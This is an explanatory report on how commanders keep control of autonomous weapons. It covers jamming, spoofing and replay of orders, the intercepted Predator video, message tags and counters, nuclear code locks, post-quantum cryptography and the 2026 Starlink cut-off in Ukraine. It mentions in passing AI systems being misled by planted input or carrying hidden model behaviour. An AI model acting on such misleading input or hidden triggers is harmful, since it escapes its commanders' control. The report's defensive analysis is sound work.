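# Keeping Command of Autonomous Weapons: Hijacking, Spoofing, Capture and Loss of Contact

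## What it means to command an autonomous weapon, and how command is lost

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This definition follows Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon policy that has governed autonomy in American weapons since 2012. The weapon may be a drone, a boat or a munition that circles until it finds a target. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, argues that the term should also cover software that directs many such machines at once. These weapons act at a distance from the people responsible for them. Those people need command authority, which is the recognised right to give the weapon orders and the practical ability to make it obey those orders and no others. Law and rank establish the right, but engineering has to provide the ability, which an enemy can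 attack.

### Six conditions of command

Suppose a commander launches an armed drone and an hour later orders it to turn back. The order has to reach the drone and be genuine, meaning that it comes from the commander, is unaltered, and is not a recording of an earlier order. The drone has to compute its position correctly, or it will turn back towards the wrong place. It has to be running the software its owners installed, because that software checks the order and moves the control surfaces. Its hardware has to be under their control. If AI interprets what the cameras and radios pick up, that interpretation has to be correct. A drone that classifies an ambulance as a rocket launcher, or a stranger's text as an instruction from headquarters, can meet every other condition and still do something no commander ordered.

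One failure is enough to lose command, and strength in one place does little for the others. The public cases fall on different conditions:

| Condition | How it can fail | Cases that test it |
|---|---|---|
| The order is genuine | Forgery or replay | The codes that lock nuclear weapons |
| The order arrives | Jamming, a fault, or a supplier that withdraws service | The 2026 cut-off of unregistered terminals for Starlink, a satellite internet service, in Ukraine; the Reaper drone that its own side shot down |
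| The machine knows where it is | False satellite signals | White Sands in 2012; the Baltic in 2026 |
| The software is unaltered | Intrusion | Testers' attacks on American weapon systems; a helicopter with mathematically verified software from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency |
| The hardware is in friendly hands | Physical capture | The RQ-170, Shahed and LUCAS drones |
| The AI reads the situation correctly | Misleading input, or a hidden behaviour in the model | AI systems misled about who is giving the orders |

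### Methods of attack and their results

Jamming transmits noise over a radio signal so that the receiver loses it. Spoofing sends a false signal or message that the receiver accepts as genuine. Replay, a similar attack, resends a recorded genuine message so that the weapon obeys it again. Interception means receiving transmissions meant for someone else. It changes nothing in the weapon, so the owner may never notice.

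Intrusion means getting into the weapon's software to read or change it, and it can happen well before launch. In *SoK*, a 2026 review of 1,899 studies on uncrewed vehicles, Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh point out that crews load routes and boundaries over the same maintenance connections they use for diagnostics, and often treat those connections as trusted. As a remedy, they describe signing software and mission plans cryptographically and having the vehicle's maintainers verify both before use. Finally, physical capture lets an enemy examine the machine itself with no time limit.

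News reports tend to call all of this "hacking", which obscures the most important question, whether the enemy watched the weapon, stopped it or directed it. Each of these needs different evidence. A stolen video file proves that the enemy watched. A crash proves that the weapon stopped, but the cause could be a broken part rather than a jammer. Proving that the enemy directed the weapon requires showing that it did what the enemy chose, and very few public cases meet that standard.

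The line between keeping and losing command is not always sharp. An attacker who feeds a weapon a false position can send it off course without giving it an order. That is more control than stopping the weapon, but less than full control. Most uncrewed systems also have a lost-link behaviour, a programmed response to losing the operator's signal, such as circling or flying home. A weapon that carries out a lost-link behaviour its commander approved is still under command, even though it is out of contact.

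### The Predator video

The clearest example of outsiders watching a drone's video without controlling the drone became public in December 2009. Militants in Iraq had used $26 off-the-shelf software to pick up live video from Predators, the armed American surveillance drones, according to the opening of a *Wall Street Journal* story carried in Small Wars Journal's *Insurgents hack U.S. drones* (2009). The evidence was on captured laptops, and an unnamed source spoke of "days and days and hours and hours of proof". IEEE Spectrum's *Iraqi Militants Tap Into UAV Video Feeds Using $25.95 COTS Software* dates the first discovery to December 2008 and a further one to July 2009, while the AFP news agency's *US fixed drones hacked by Iraqi insurgents* (2009) mentions only July.

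A senior defence official quoted in HeraldNet's *Insurgents intercepted drone spy videos, Pentagon says* said there was no evidence that the militants could jam the signals or take control. Anonymous officials had reason to play the matter down, but the aircraft's design supports their claim. The security expert Bruce Schneier explained in *Intercepting Predator Video*, an essay from the same month, that the command channel had always been encrypted but the video channel, the only one the militants had got into, had not.

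The video was left unencrypted mostly because of the difficulty of managing keys, the secret numbers on which encryption depends. Pilots sat at desks on American bases, where guarding a key is fairly easy. The video went out to soldiers and allies of many nationalities and clearances, on many kinds of field terminals, and every one of them would have needed a key. *Intercepting U.S. Surveillance Videos* (2009), a blog post by the Columbia computer scientist Steven Bellovin, adds that the design dated from about 1995, when equipment to encrypt video was uncommon and might have added considerable cost and weight. By the time the threat changed, the military owned a large stock of ground stations built to receive an unencrypted signal. Bellovin also rejected the idea that a weak, line-of-sight signal is safe. From a drone at 1,500 metres over flat country, line of sight reaches almost 140 kilometres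 in every direction.

Schneier thought the decision not to encrypt was "almost certainly" right, since a soldier who misses the video because a key failed to load is worse off than one whose enemy catches random snatches of it. Bellovin called the affair a shocking breach, though he acknowledged the same trade-off. Schneier's argument is decent on eavesdropping but leaves out tampering. *Pentagon plays down security breach with US drones* (De Luce, 2009), published the day after the story broke, reported that officers had discussed in 2004 and 2005 whether Russia or China might doctor the video. One officer described the fear as video "intercepted, manipulated and then fed to the commanders in the field". Senior members of the Joint Staff dismissed the concern, and no public evidence suggests that anyone ever doctored the video.

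Still, the officers had identified an important danger. An enemy who can falsify what a commander sees may trick the commander into giving a genuine order to aim the weapon where the enemy wants, without touching the command channel. To guard against this, the commander needs proof of where the pictures came from, which keeping them secret does not provide.

Securing the drones' video feeds took years. In 2009 a defence official told reporters that the problem had been "taken care of". Nextgov's *Most U.S. drones openly broadcast secret video feeds* (2012), relaying a report in *Wired*, reported that over half of the Predator and Reaper fleet was still sending unsecured video. *Majority of US drones still openly broadcasting secret video*, which covered the same findings, gave 2014 as the date for refitting the whole fleet.

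### Why encryption does not prove who sent an order

Encryption scrambles a message so that only a holder of the right key can read it. Authentication checks that a message came from its stated sender and that nobody has altered it. CCSDS's *Space Data Link Security Protocol* (2024), a report from a standards committee of the world's main space agencies, warns spacecraft designers that encryption by itself gives confidentiality but neither authentication nor integrity, and can create "a false sense of security".

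Encryption alone does not prove that an order is genuine, because an altered message can still be decrypted and a plain cipher has no way to mark the result as wrong. A genuine order that an attacker records and resends is a worse problem, since it decrypts correctly. Authentication, in turn, does not keep an order secret, because a sender can attach proof of origin to an order that everybody can read. CCSDS therefore treats authentication, integrity, confidentiality and protection against replay as four separate goals for a command link. Where a mission needs all four, its method is to encrypt the order first and then authenticate the encrypted text. The receiver reverses these steps, so it can reject a forgery before decrypting anything.

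### A worked example: the tag and the counter

A common way to authenticate an order is to attach a tag, a short string of bits that only a holder of the key can compute. *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2005), written for NIST, the US standards institute, sets out one such method.

The command station and the weapon share a secret key *K*. The station gives each order *M* a number *n*, one higher than the last. It feeds the number and the order, together with the key, into a fixed function and keeps *t* bits of the output as the tag:

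$$T = \mathrm{MAC}_K(n \,\|\, M)$$

(The two bars mean "joined end to end", and MAC stands for message authentication code.) The station transmits *n*, *M* and *T*. The weapon recomputes the tag from the *n* and *M* it received, using its own copy of *K*, and compares the result with the *T* it received. If the tags differ, it discards the order. If they match, it checks that *n* is higher than the number of the last order it accepted, and only then carries out the order and stores *n*.

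If the function that computes the tag is secure, an enemy who forges an order without the key can only guess its tag. One guess at a $t$-bit tag succeeds with probability $2^{-t}$, which is 1 in 4,294,967,296 for a 32-bit tag and about 1 in $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ for a 128-bit tag.

The shorter tag looks safe enough until one remembers that the enemy may guess more than once. At a thousand guesses a second, a weapon that never stopped listening would hear every possible 32-bit tag in about fifty days. For 128 bits the same exercise takes some $10^{28}$ years. Dworkin accordingly advises at least 64 bits for most uses and a limit on failed attempts, and he gives a rule for trading one against the other:

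$$t \ge \log_2\left(\frac{\text{failures allowed}}{\text{risk accepted}}\right)$$

With 1,024 failures allowed and a one-in-a-million risk, 30 bits will do. The limit covers every device that holds the key, so a thousand drones with one key between them have to share a single allowance of failures. (In June 2024 NIST (2024) opened the tag-length guidance to public comment as part of a periodic review.)

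Replay fails for a different reason. Suppose the enemy recorded order 41, "proceed to the northern area", when the commander sent it, and the weapon has since accepted order 57, a recall. If the enemy transmits order 41 again, its tag is correct because the real station computed it, but the weapon rejects the order because 41 is lower than 57. Relabelling it as order 58 does not help, since the tag was computed using the original number and no longer matches. Without the counter, the replay would work. As Dworkin explains, a valid tag shows that a key holder once produced the message, but someone else may be sending it now.

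Real systems look much like this. Koller describes a space mission whose commands carry a 30-bit counter and a 128-bit tag. Thirty bits allow about 1.07 billion commands, or one every second for 34 years, before the counter runs out and old numbers could repeat.

All these odds assume that the underlying cipher is sound, and a warning in December 2026 gives some reason for caution about that. US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", though the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes a British official who confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but would not name the algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether it affects tags of this kind. Designers can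 build such tags on AES-256, a shared-key cipher. It was on the National Security Agency's list of quantum-resistant algorithms that Stern (2026) presented in March 2026, before the warning.

### What the tag cannot do

The arithmetic above no longer applies if the enemy has the key. He can then compute the correct tag for any order and give it a high enough number, and the weapon will accept it with certainty, whether the tag has 32 bits or 128. In a shared-key system, the weapon must carry the same secret as the command station, so a captured drone contains what the enemy needs to forge orders. Designers can limit the damage by giving each weapon its own key, so that losing one weapon exposes only that weapon. They can also use digital signatures, in which the weapon holds only a public key that can verify orders but not produce them.

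A weapon that has been given a false position can carry out a genuine order in the wrong place. For example, a commander might order it to patrol a certain square of sea and attack warships inside it. The tag matches and the counter is fresh, but if false satellite signals have shifted the weapon's computed position by thirty kilometres, it will carry out the order over the wrong water. The tag authenticates the order but doesn't verify the weapon's information about its surroundings. It also can't get an order through jamming, stop altered software from skipping the check, or correct an AI that mistakes a ferry for a frigate. The tag therefore secures only the first of the six conditions, and only while the key stays secret.

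### Autonomy cuts both ways

According to CSIS, today's drones share one critical weakness, their dependence on a continuous link to a human operator. When jamming, hills or distance break that link, most of them fall or drift off course. One solution is a fibre-optic cable that unrolls behind the vehicle. Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh note that radio jamming and spoofing do not affect light in a fibre, although the cable restricts range and movement. The other solution is autonomy. Jamming the command link does not affect a weapon that needs no orders after launch, and if the weapon also stops accepting orders, an enemy has no command channel through which to send forged ones.

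It is hard to say how close anyone has come to this. CSIS states that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia's V2U drone is the nearest, but a few pages later it states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. Narrower functions, such as target recognition and help with navigation, are routine there.

Autonomy leaves fewer people in a position to notice trouble. According to CSIS, a single small attack drone in Ukraine occupies three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, and a commander who decides on the strike. Armies are eager to cut that labour, but each of those people might also notice that the drone is heading the wrong way.

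Even partial autonomy can hide a problem from an operator who is paying attention. *Autonomous Cybersecurity and AI Risk Management for Uncrewed Systems* (Sheh, Geappen and Harriss, 2024) gives the example of a drone that corrects for wind by itself. Its pilot sees it moving slowly over the ground and thinks it has plenty in reserve, when it is actually flying into a strong headwind near its mechanical limit. He may lose the aircraft on the next sharp manoeuvre. The example doesn't involve an attack, but a machine that smoothly corrects for disturbances could hide the early signs of one in the same way. Sheh and colleagues also observe that less human oversight often comes with more connections, because the machine now fetches mission data that a person used to handle. A design that removes the pilot's link may therefore add several others.

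Autonomy also increases the effect a single order can have. Someone who forges commands to a piloted drone has to keep forging them, while the pilot can see the results and try to counter them. With an autonomous weapon, one false order may be enough, because the weapon can carry it through to an attack with nobody watching.

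## Codes that lock nuclear weapons, and the authentication of orders

Armed forces faced the danger of one wrong order long before autonomous drones existed. By 1960 the United States kept many nuclear weapons in Europe, some of them loaded on allied aircraft and ready for use. American soldiers had legal custody of those bombs, but when members of Congress toured the bases late that year, the physicist Harold Agnew, who travelled with them, saw loaded allied jets guarded by a single young American with a rifle.

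According to the National Security Archive, a Washington library of declassified records, President Kennedy wondered whether such arrangements were legal. He and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to allies until there were plans to put locks on them. Concern extended beyond allies. An Archive briefing reposted by OpEdNews quotes an official named Pender, who read two papers on the subject and felt that units in the field would use their weapons "when and how they see fit", without waiting for the president.

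### Kennedy's decision

The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains Kennedy's order of 6 June 1962 and a memo from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who had estimated the cost of five versions of the programme. The cheapest would have taken a year and cost $2.9 million, and covered the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied aircraft on alert. Kennedy chose the broadest, which would put locks on all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether held by American or allied forces, by August 1964 for $23.4 million. In March 1963, the US National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the programme the country's top priority rating.

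A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. The people who hold the code can be far away, and a guard, pilot or general with the bomb in front of him has to ask a higher headquarters for it.

Wiesner listed four things such a lock might do, from easiest to hardest: stop a deranged individual, satisfy the legal and political requirement of American control, prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or in battle, and make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that seized it. He thought existing precautions already partly achieved the first, and that the last would be impossible until engineers could make a weapon destroy itself when tampered with. So even the sponsors of the 1962 lock did not present it as protection against an enemy who had captured a weapon and could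 work on it.

### Always and never

Nuclear planners speak of the always/never problem. A weapon must always work when the proper authority orders its use and must never work otherwise, and a measure that helps meet one requirement can make the other harder to meet. The Joint Chiefs of Staff resisted the locks because they doubted that any one device could improve both safety and readiness, and they put readiness first.

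Their objection is easy to put in numbers. Let *r* be the chance that an unlocked weapon works and *c* the chance that the code reaches its crew in time:

$$P(\text{works when needed}) = r \times c$$

With made-up values of 0.95 and 0.90, the lock cuts the chance of success from 95% to 85.5%, without a single faulty part.

On *r*, Wiesner wrote that the hardware was so simple that people now generally agreed it would not make the weapons less reliable. On *c*, he wrote that headquarters could send the unlocking number wherever it could send the order to fire, and that if it could not send the order, it had no real control anyway. This is a good reply, because a crew that has heard nothing from above is not supposed to fire, so a missing code makes no difference in that case. The lock reduces readiness only where commanders intended to let the crew fire without hearing from anyone, because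 headquarters might have been destroyed by then.

He also let the president reverse this in an emergency. Headquarters could release the numbers to the American custodian at the field unit, which would restore the readiness and the risks of 1962. Who holds the code therefore matters at least as much as the lock, because moving the code up the chain of command strengthens "never" and moving it down strengthens "always".

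### The zeros dispute, and Britain's submarines

Commanders who dislike a lock can leave it in place and make its code worthless. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for the American land-based Minuteman missile, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the missiles' unlocking codes to all zeros so that nothing would delay a launch, and had kept them that way until 1977. He recalled that under his checklist in the early 1970s, crews had to make sure the panel showed only zeros. The Air Force contradicted him in a 2014 reply to Congress, saying it had never used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman.

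The public record does not settle whether the working Minuteman code was all zeros. Minuteman was a separate question from the weapons in Europe, and the catalogue entry for the US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) shows that the Pentagon was still postponing a decision on it in August 1963, pending a feasibility report. Blair's account is first-hand and specific, but a checklist that calls for zeros could mean either that zeros were the working code or that they were merely the panel's resting position and the real code was somewhere else. The Air Force had access to the records and also an obvious reason to deny the charge. An inspector who examined only the hardware would have found a lock in either case. Similarly, an auditor who examines only a drone fleet's hardware cannot tell whether anyone changed the keys from the factory setting.

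Britain did not put such locks on its missile submarines. The BBC reported in 2007 that a submarine's crew can launch without receiving a code from shore. The force exists to strike back after an attack that may have killed everyone entitled to send a code, so keeping the code in London would give an enemy one more reason to destroy London first. Instead, the prime minister leaves each submarine a sealed letter with instructions for such an attack. The Royal Navy had also taken offence at the idea that its officers might fire against orders.

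This is a coherent choice, but it depends on the crew. Several officers have to act together to launch, and the navy has spent years selecting and training them. An uncrewed weapon has nobody aboard who could take the place of the lock.

### The two-person rule

Codes keep out people who lack them, but they do not stop an officer who legitimately holds a code from misusing it. To guard against this, American forces use the two-person rule. Nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or the means of releasing one, and each of the two people present must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a Minuteman launch centre, two officers must turn their keys together, at stations too far apart for one person to reach both.

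If one officer in 10,000 would abuse the position, and officers are paired at random, then one pair in 100 million consists of two such officers. The real protection is weaker because the two share a bunker for months and may come to share a grievance, one may outrank the other, and a good enough lie will fool both. The two-person rule also fails unnoticed if the second person stops checking what the first is doing.

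Requiring a second person to approve every order to an autonomous weapon would bring back the labour that armies want autonomy to save. It makes more sense to require two people for the few acts that affect the whole fleet, such as issuing keys, approving new software or loading a list of permitted targets. Cryptographers can enforce this by dividing a signing key between several custodians, so that none of them can produce a valid signature alone. An insider would then need an accomplice to send a false update to a thousand drones, though a single operator could still misdirect one drone.

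### How far the comparison with drones holds

As with nuclear weapons, having an autonomous weapon should not be enough to be able to use it. Much of the rest of how nuclear weapons are controlled changes with the number of weapons.

If a drone made one unauthorised attack in every million sorties, an army flying 5,000 drones a day would see nearly two such attacks a year. At the same rate, a few hundred bombs in guarded vaults would probably never produce one. Preventing unauthorised use, the "never" side, therefore needs more care as the fleet grows. Ensuring that each weapon works when authorised, the "always" side, matters less, because if one drone wrongly stays locked, its owner can launch another. On that reasoning, designers of expendable weapons should accept more refusals than the Joint Chiefs would have. The exception is a failure that hits every drone at once. If all of them need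 a code from the same server, losing the server grounds the fleet, possibly while troops are relying on it.

A nuclear lock also guards one grave decision, whereas a drone receives a stream of small orders, such as where to fly, what to look at and when to return. If each order needed a code from headquarters, operators would soon be sharing the codes or writing them on the equipment. A workable design would use ordinary authentication for movement and a separate code, held at a higher level of command, for arming the warhead. That code would still give less control than it does over a bomb, because an unlocked bomb can only detonate, whereas an autonomous weapon may choose several targets over several hours. A valid code proves only that someone permitted the weapon to start. The permission therefore has to include limits on area, time and type of target, and the weapon can stay within them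 only if it can determine its position and correctly identify what its sensors detect.

Guards surround nuclear weapons for decades, though the guarding has lapsed. *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Europe* (Kristensen, 2005) describes American units at European bases in the 1990s that received untrained staff, and most of these units had commanders new to that level of command. This continued until the Air Force put new procedures and resources into the problem in 1994. Attack drones, by contrast, are flown at the enemy without guards, and their owners expect to lose some intact. Wiesner had met a lesser version of this difficulty with the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon light enough for infantry. His programme offered no lock for it because it was so small and might be so near the front. Many attack drones are smaller than the Davy Crockett and also cross the front.

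### Shared keys and signatures over decades

Unlike the physical locks of 1962, modern command links rely on mathematics, and mathematicians may find a weakness while the weapon is still in service. A service life of decades therefore affects the choice between shared-key tags, as in the earlier example, and digital signatures.

| Method | What a captured weapon gives away | Size of the proof | Main long-term danger |
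|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-key tag (AES-256) | The means to forge orders to every weapon with that key | 16 bytes | Theft of the key |
| Elliptic-curve signature (384-bit) | Nothing that helps to forge | 96 bytes | A large quantum computer, or better mathematics |
| Lattice signature (ML-DSA-87) | Nothing that helps to forge | 4,627 bytes | Better mathematics |
| Hash-based signature (LMS or XMSS) | Nothing that helps to forge | Usually a few thousand bytes | The signer using a one-time key twice |

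Shared-key methods should remain secure against quantum computers. The best general quantum attack on AES-256 would reduce the search from $2^{256}$ keys to about $2^{128}$ steps, which is still infeasible. A large quantum computer would break the older signature methods, RSA and elliptic curves. Their replacements come from post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers and should withstand attacks by quantum ones. Post-quantum signatures are large, and the time they take to send is a problem under jamming. Over a slow radio link of 9,600 bits a second, an ML-DSA-87 signature takes almost four seconds to send, while a 16-byte shared-key tag takes about a hundredth of a second.

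A sensible design uses both signatures and tags. Signatures protect what rarely changes and matters to every weapon, while tags, with a different key for each weapon, protect the daily orders. The NSA's approved list, as Stern presented it, allows this because it includes AES-256, ML-DSA-87 for signatures in general, and LMS or XMSS for signing software and firmware. LMS and XMSS are hash-based, and each of their keys can sign only a fixed number of times, so they suit a factory with a few firmware releases a year better than a command post that sends orders daily.

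A signature method has to stay secure until the last vehicle that relies on it retires. Someone who breaks the method in 2045 gains nothing by forging an order dated 2027, but he gains a great deal if a vehicle bought in 2027 is still in service and still accepts signatures made with it. Encryption has to protect a message from the moment an enemy records it until the contents no longer need to be secret. The Columbia computer scientist Steven Bellovin, in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), observed that the NSA has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more.

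In December, the NSA (2026) warned that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust (the built-in keys and code on which all of a device's later checks depend) may be impossible to update after purchase, so a wrong choice now could mean replacing hardware later. A drone that survives for three weeks avoids this problem, but the key that signs software for its whole production line may have to last for decades.

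The federal migration plan in OMB's *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) exempts national security systems, which under American law include equipment integral to a weapon. According to Wiley Connect's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, all new purchases for those systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 2027, and everything must use them by 2035. ExecutiveGov reports that the Department of War is also looking for encryption software that it can use by the end of 2029 without changing hardware. Such software would help protect radio traffic but could not replace a key fixed in a chip.

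### The findings of November and December 2026

Two separate pieces of news arrived within days of each other, and many people mistook them for one story. The first, which was public and mostly theoretical, came on 30 November, when Anthropic published four papers of results that an internal version of its Claude model had found. Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one paper describes a way for a quantum computer to attack the lattice problems behind the new standards, and that the other three support the security of lattice systems.

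A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and lattice cryptography relies on the difficulty of certain searches in that grid. The new standards use structured lattices, whose repeating algebraic pattern makes them efficient and also gives an attacker something to exploit. For lattices of this kind whose number of blocks stays fixed, the attack's running time grows roughly like

$$n^{c \log_2 n} = 2^{\,c(\log_2 n)^2}$$

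where *n* is the size of each block and *c* is a constant. This grows far more slowly than an exponential, which is why the result startled people. But the constant decides what the attack costs in practice. The standards fix *n* at 256, so the exponent is 64*c*, and a *c* of 16 already means $2^{1024}$ steps.

Outside cryptographers in the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), several of whom saw the results two weeks early, assessed the attack in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). They found that even against the smallest versions of the standards, it would need far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations, vastly more than older attacks that are already out of reach. The standards also gain strength by adding blocks rather than enlarging them, so the slow growth does not apply to them directly. Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks by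 ordinary computers. CIRG still expects the quantum attack to improve, and it recommends choosing the highest security level an application can support, combining methods that rest on different mathematics, and building systems whose algorithms their owners can replace quickly. After assessing the same research, NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

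The second piece of news was the American agencies' warning on 2 December about cryptography already in use. The details of that warning are secret. A day later Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told reporters that the discovery was "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's papers. According to Martin, Whitehouse would not say whether it involved quantum computers, and he expected its use to remain limited to states rather than criminals. His agency kept its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems.

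On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) stated that their researchers, working separately with unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. Neither company named an algorithm or published a method, but both are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned.

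Outsiders have made a plausible guess based on the algorithms the NSA listed. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, noticed that the NSA told owners to look for elliptic curves of the common 256-bit size but still allowed a larger curve and RSA as stopgaps. He concluded that the smaller curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and Bellovin read the advisory in much the same way. However, Matishak and Martin point out that the guidance does not describe any algorithm on the list as broken.

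The shared-key tags in the earlier example are probably sound. The recommended remedy, moving to post-quantum cryptography, replaces signatures and key exchange but keeps AES, so it would not help if the discovery had weakened AES-256.

None of these statements names a military system or command link, or shows that anyone can forge an order to a weapon. The NSA addressed its warning to the owners of military networks, but Matishak and Martin report that none of the methods it told them to remove is approved for national security systems. An American weapon built to the current rules should therefore not contain them. Equipment built under older rules, allied equipment and drones assembled from commercial parts may well contain them, but there is no public count. Even if a weapon relies on a weak curve, an attacker would still need enough computing power to break it and a way to get a signal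 to the weapon.

A weapon has to use its current signature algorithm to check any order to replace that algorithm. The owner can send the new software by radio as long as an enemy cannot forge the old signatures. Once an enemy can forge them, the weapon cannot distinguish the owner's update from the enemy's, and someone has to go to each weapon and change the software by hand.

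## The 2026 cut-off of unregistered Starlink terminals in Ukraine

Many drones in Ukraine receive their orders through Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, so the orders arrive only while a private American company provides the connection. In February 2026 SpaceX shut Russian forces out of the service, and in October Ukraine's own drones began losing their connections. People steer most of these drones, so few count as autonomous weapons, but an autonomous weapon that relied on a satellite link for recall orders would depend in the same way on the company providing it.

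### Smuggled terminals on strike drones

SpaceX has never sold Starlink in Russia, and the service does not work there, but it does work in Ukraine, including the parts Russia occupies. *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?* (Kolomychenko, 2026) describes reports from 2024 that Russian troops were using terminals imported through third countries and registered to front men. At first the troops mostly used them on the ground, for internet access and relaying drone video.

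A Starlink terminal mounted on the drone itself let the operator watch through the camera and steer all the way to the target, even a moving one. An ordinary long-range attack drone flies to stored coordinates, and Ukrainian jammers could throw off its navigation. The Starlink link runs up to satellites, so hills and the curve of the earth do not block it, and jammers on the ground have trouble reaching it.

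According to Kostyantyn Kryvolap, a former aviation engineer interviewed in Euromaidan Press' *Can Starlink block Russian drones?*, Russia had tried mounting Starlink terminals on drones by 2024 without much success and reached significant volumes only in January 2026. The terminals appeared on long-range Shaheds, on the smaller Molniya and BM-35 attack drones, and on reconnaissance aircraft. Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026) describes how Rubikon, a special drone unit of the Russian defence ministry, used video-guided drones in late 2025 to hit moving vehicles on the highway from Dnipro to Pokrovsk, the main Ukrainian supply route in western Donbas. On 27 January, Shaheds reportedly carrying Starlink struck a passenger train in Kharkiv region.

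### The speed limit and the register

SpaceX first responded, at the end of January, by disconnecting any terminal moving faster than a set speed. TWZ's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk’s Starlink Restrictions* puts the threshold at roughly 75 to 90 km/h, just under the cruising speed of the fixed-wing drones Russia was using. A speed limit is quick to impose because SpaceX does not need to know who owns a terminal, but for the same reason it also disconnects friendly drones. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the Ukrainian defence ministry, apologised to units that had lost service. Ukraine's military drones could stay connected at higher speeds only through special accounts on Starshield, the military version of Starlink, which had no speed limit.

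The second measure was a register of approved terminals. The Ukrainian cabinet adopted this "white list" on 2 February, and SpaceX agreed to disconnect all other terminals in Ukraine. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine launches verification of Starlink terminals* (2026) explains that private users registered at a public service centre, firms through the government's Diia portal, and soldiers through a secure channel in DELTA, the army's battle-management system. Unregistered terminals stopped working around 4 and 5 February.

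A white list suited this problem because Ukraine could not list Russia's terminals, which were registered abroad under other people's names, but could in principle list its own. The cost of a mistake falls on the other side, though. If the defenders keep a blacklist and miss an enemy terminal, the enemy stays connected. If they keep a white list and miss one of their own, a friendly unit loses its link. Kryvolap estimated that Ukraine had about 30,000 terminals in use. If soldiers had failed to register 2% of them, 600 would have gone silent. (Kolomychenko writes of hundreds of thousands of terminals, which gives some idea of how hard it was to list them.)

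Some Ukrainian units lost service. A soldier told Politico that unregistered Ukrainian terminals had stopped working in places, and TWZ reports that officials were updating the list only once a day. Many units had bought their own equipment. "Half the stuff is off the books," one serviceman told Euromaidan Press, and earlier attempts to collect the data had failed because soldiers feared that headquarters would take their terminals away. *Russians cut off from the Starlink system*, an analysis by the Warsaw research centre OSW, reports Beskrestnov's assurance that the cut-off caused Ukrainian forces no serious problems because the vast majority had registered in time. He was responsible for the issue and had an interest in saying so, but nobody has produced evidence of a wide Ukrainian blackout.

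### What the register authenticated

The register shows whether a terminal is approved, but not who is holding it. If Russian troops captured a registered terminal, it would keep working until its owners reported the loss and someone removed it from the list. Removal might take a day if it followed the same daily schedule as additions.

Registration was also weak evidence of ownership. To get soldiers to cooperate, the ministry promised that they would not have to put their terminals on their unit's books or hand over their account data. That was probably the right decision in wartime, but it meant that the list relied on soldiers' word that their terminals were friendly. Kolomychenko reports that Russian forces tried to exploit this kind of gap by recruiting Ukrainian citizens to register smuggled terminals as their own. A terminal registered that way passes the check.

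The register also does not authenticate orders. Starlink carries data without checking whether it is a recall, an attack order or a soldier's message home. A drone that obeyed any command arriving over an approved terminal would not be verifying who sent it, so it still needs the tag and counter described earlier. The register stops the enemy from using the network to send genuine orders to its own drones.

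### Effects on Russian forces

Beskrestnov said that the cut-off was "a disaster" for the enemy, that all command of troops had gone down and that assaults had stopped in many areas. bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026) cites a source in the Ukrainian General Staff who reported only fewer attacks in some areas. The partisan group Atesh claimed that twelve Russian soldiers died in friendly fire caused by the lack of communications, but TWZ could not verify this.

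Russian accounts confirm that losing Starlink hurt Russian forces. Andrey Medvedev, a Moscow politician and state broadcasting executive, wrote of "a hellish mess". The military channel Two Majors acknowledged that troops had relied on "grey" Starlinks, and another channel, Colonelcassad, saw no alternative of the same quality. Soldiers appealed to the public for money to buy radio equipment. These admissions are stronger evidence than the Ukrainian claims because they embarrassed the people making them, although bloggers who raise funds for the army also gain from describing shortages. *‘Don’t believe in fairy tales’* (Post, 2026) reports that, according to a Ukrainian deputy battalion commander, Russian drone pilots had gone back to passing information by radio, where he could intercept it.

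Independent analysts found a smaller effect. Kolomychenko expected "inconvenience and inefficiency, but not the collapse of command systems", since Russian units still had military radios and fibre-optic cables behind the front. OSW's account of the same week supports her view. Russian forces depended mainly on traditional communications for several days, which by some accounts limited their activity, but they still took more districts of Kostiantynivka and, after months of fighting, the town of Shakhove. These advances would have been difficult if command had failed everywhere.

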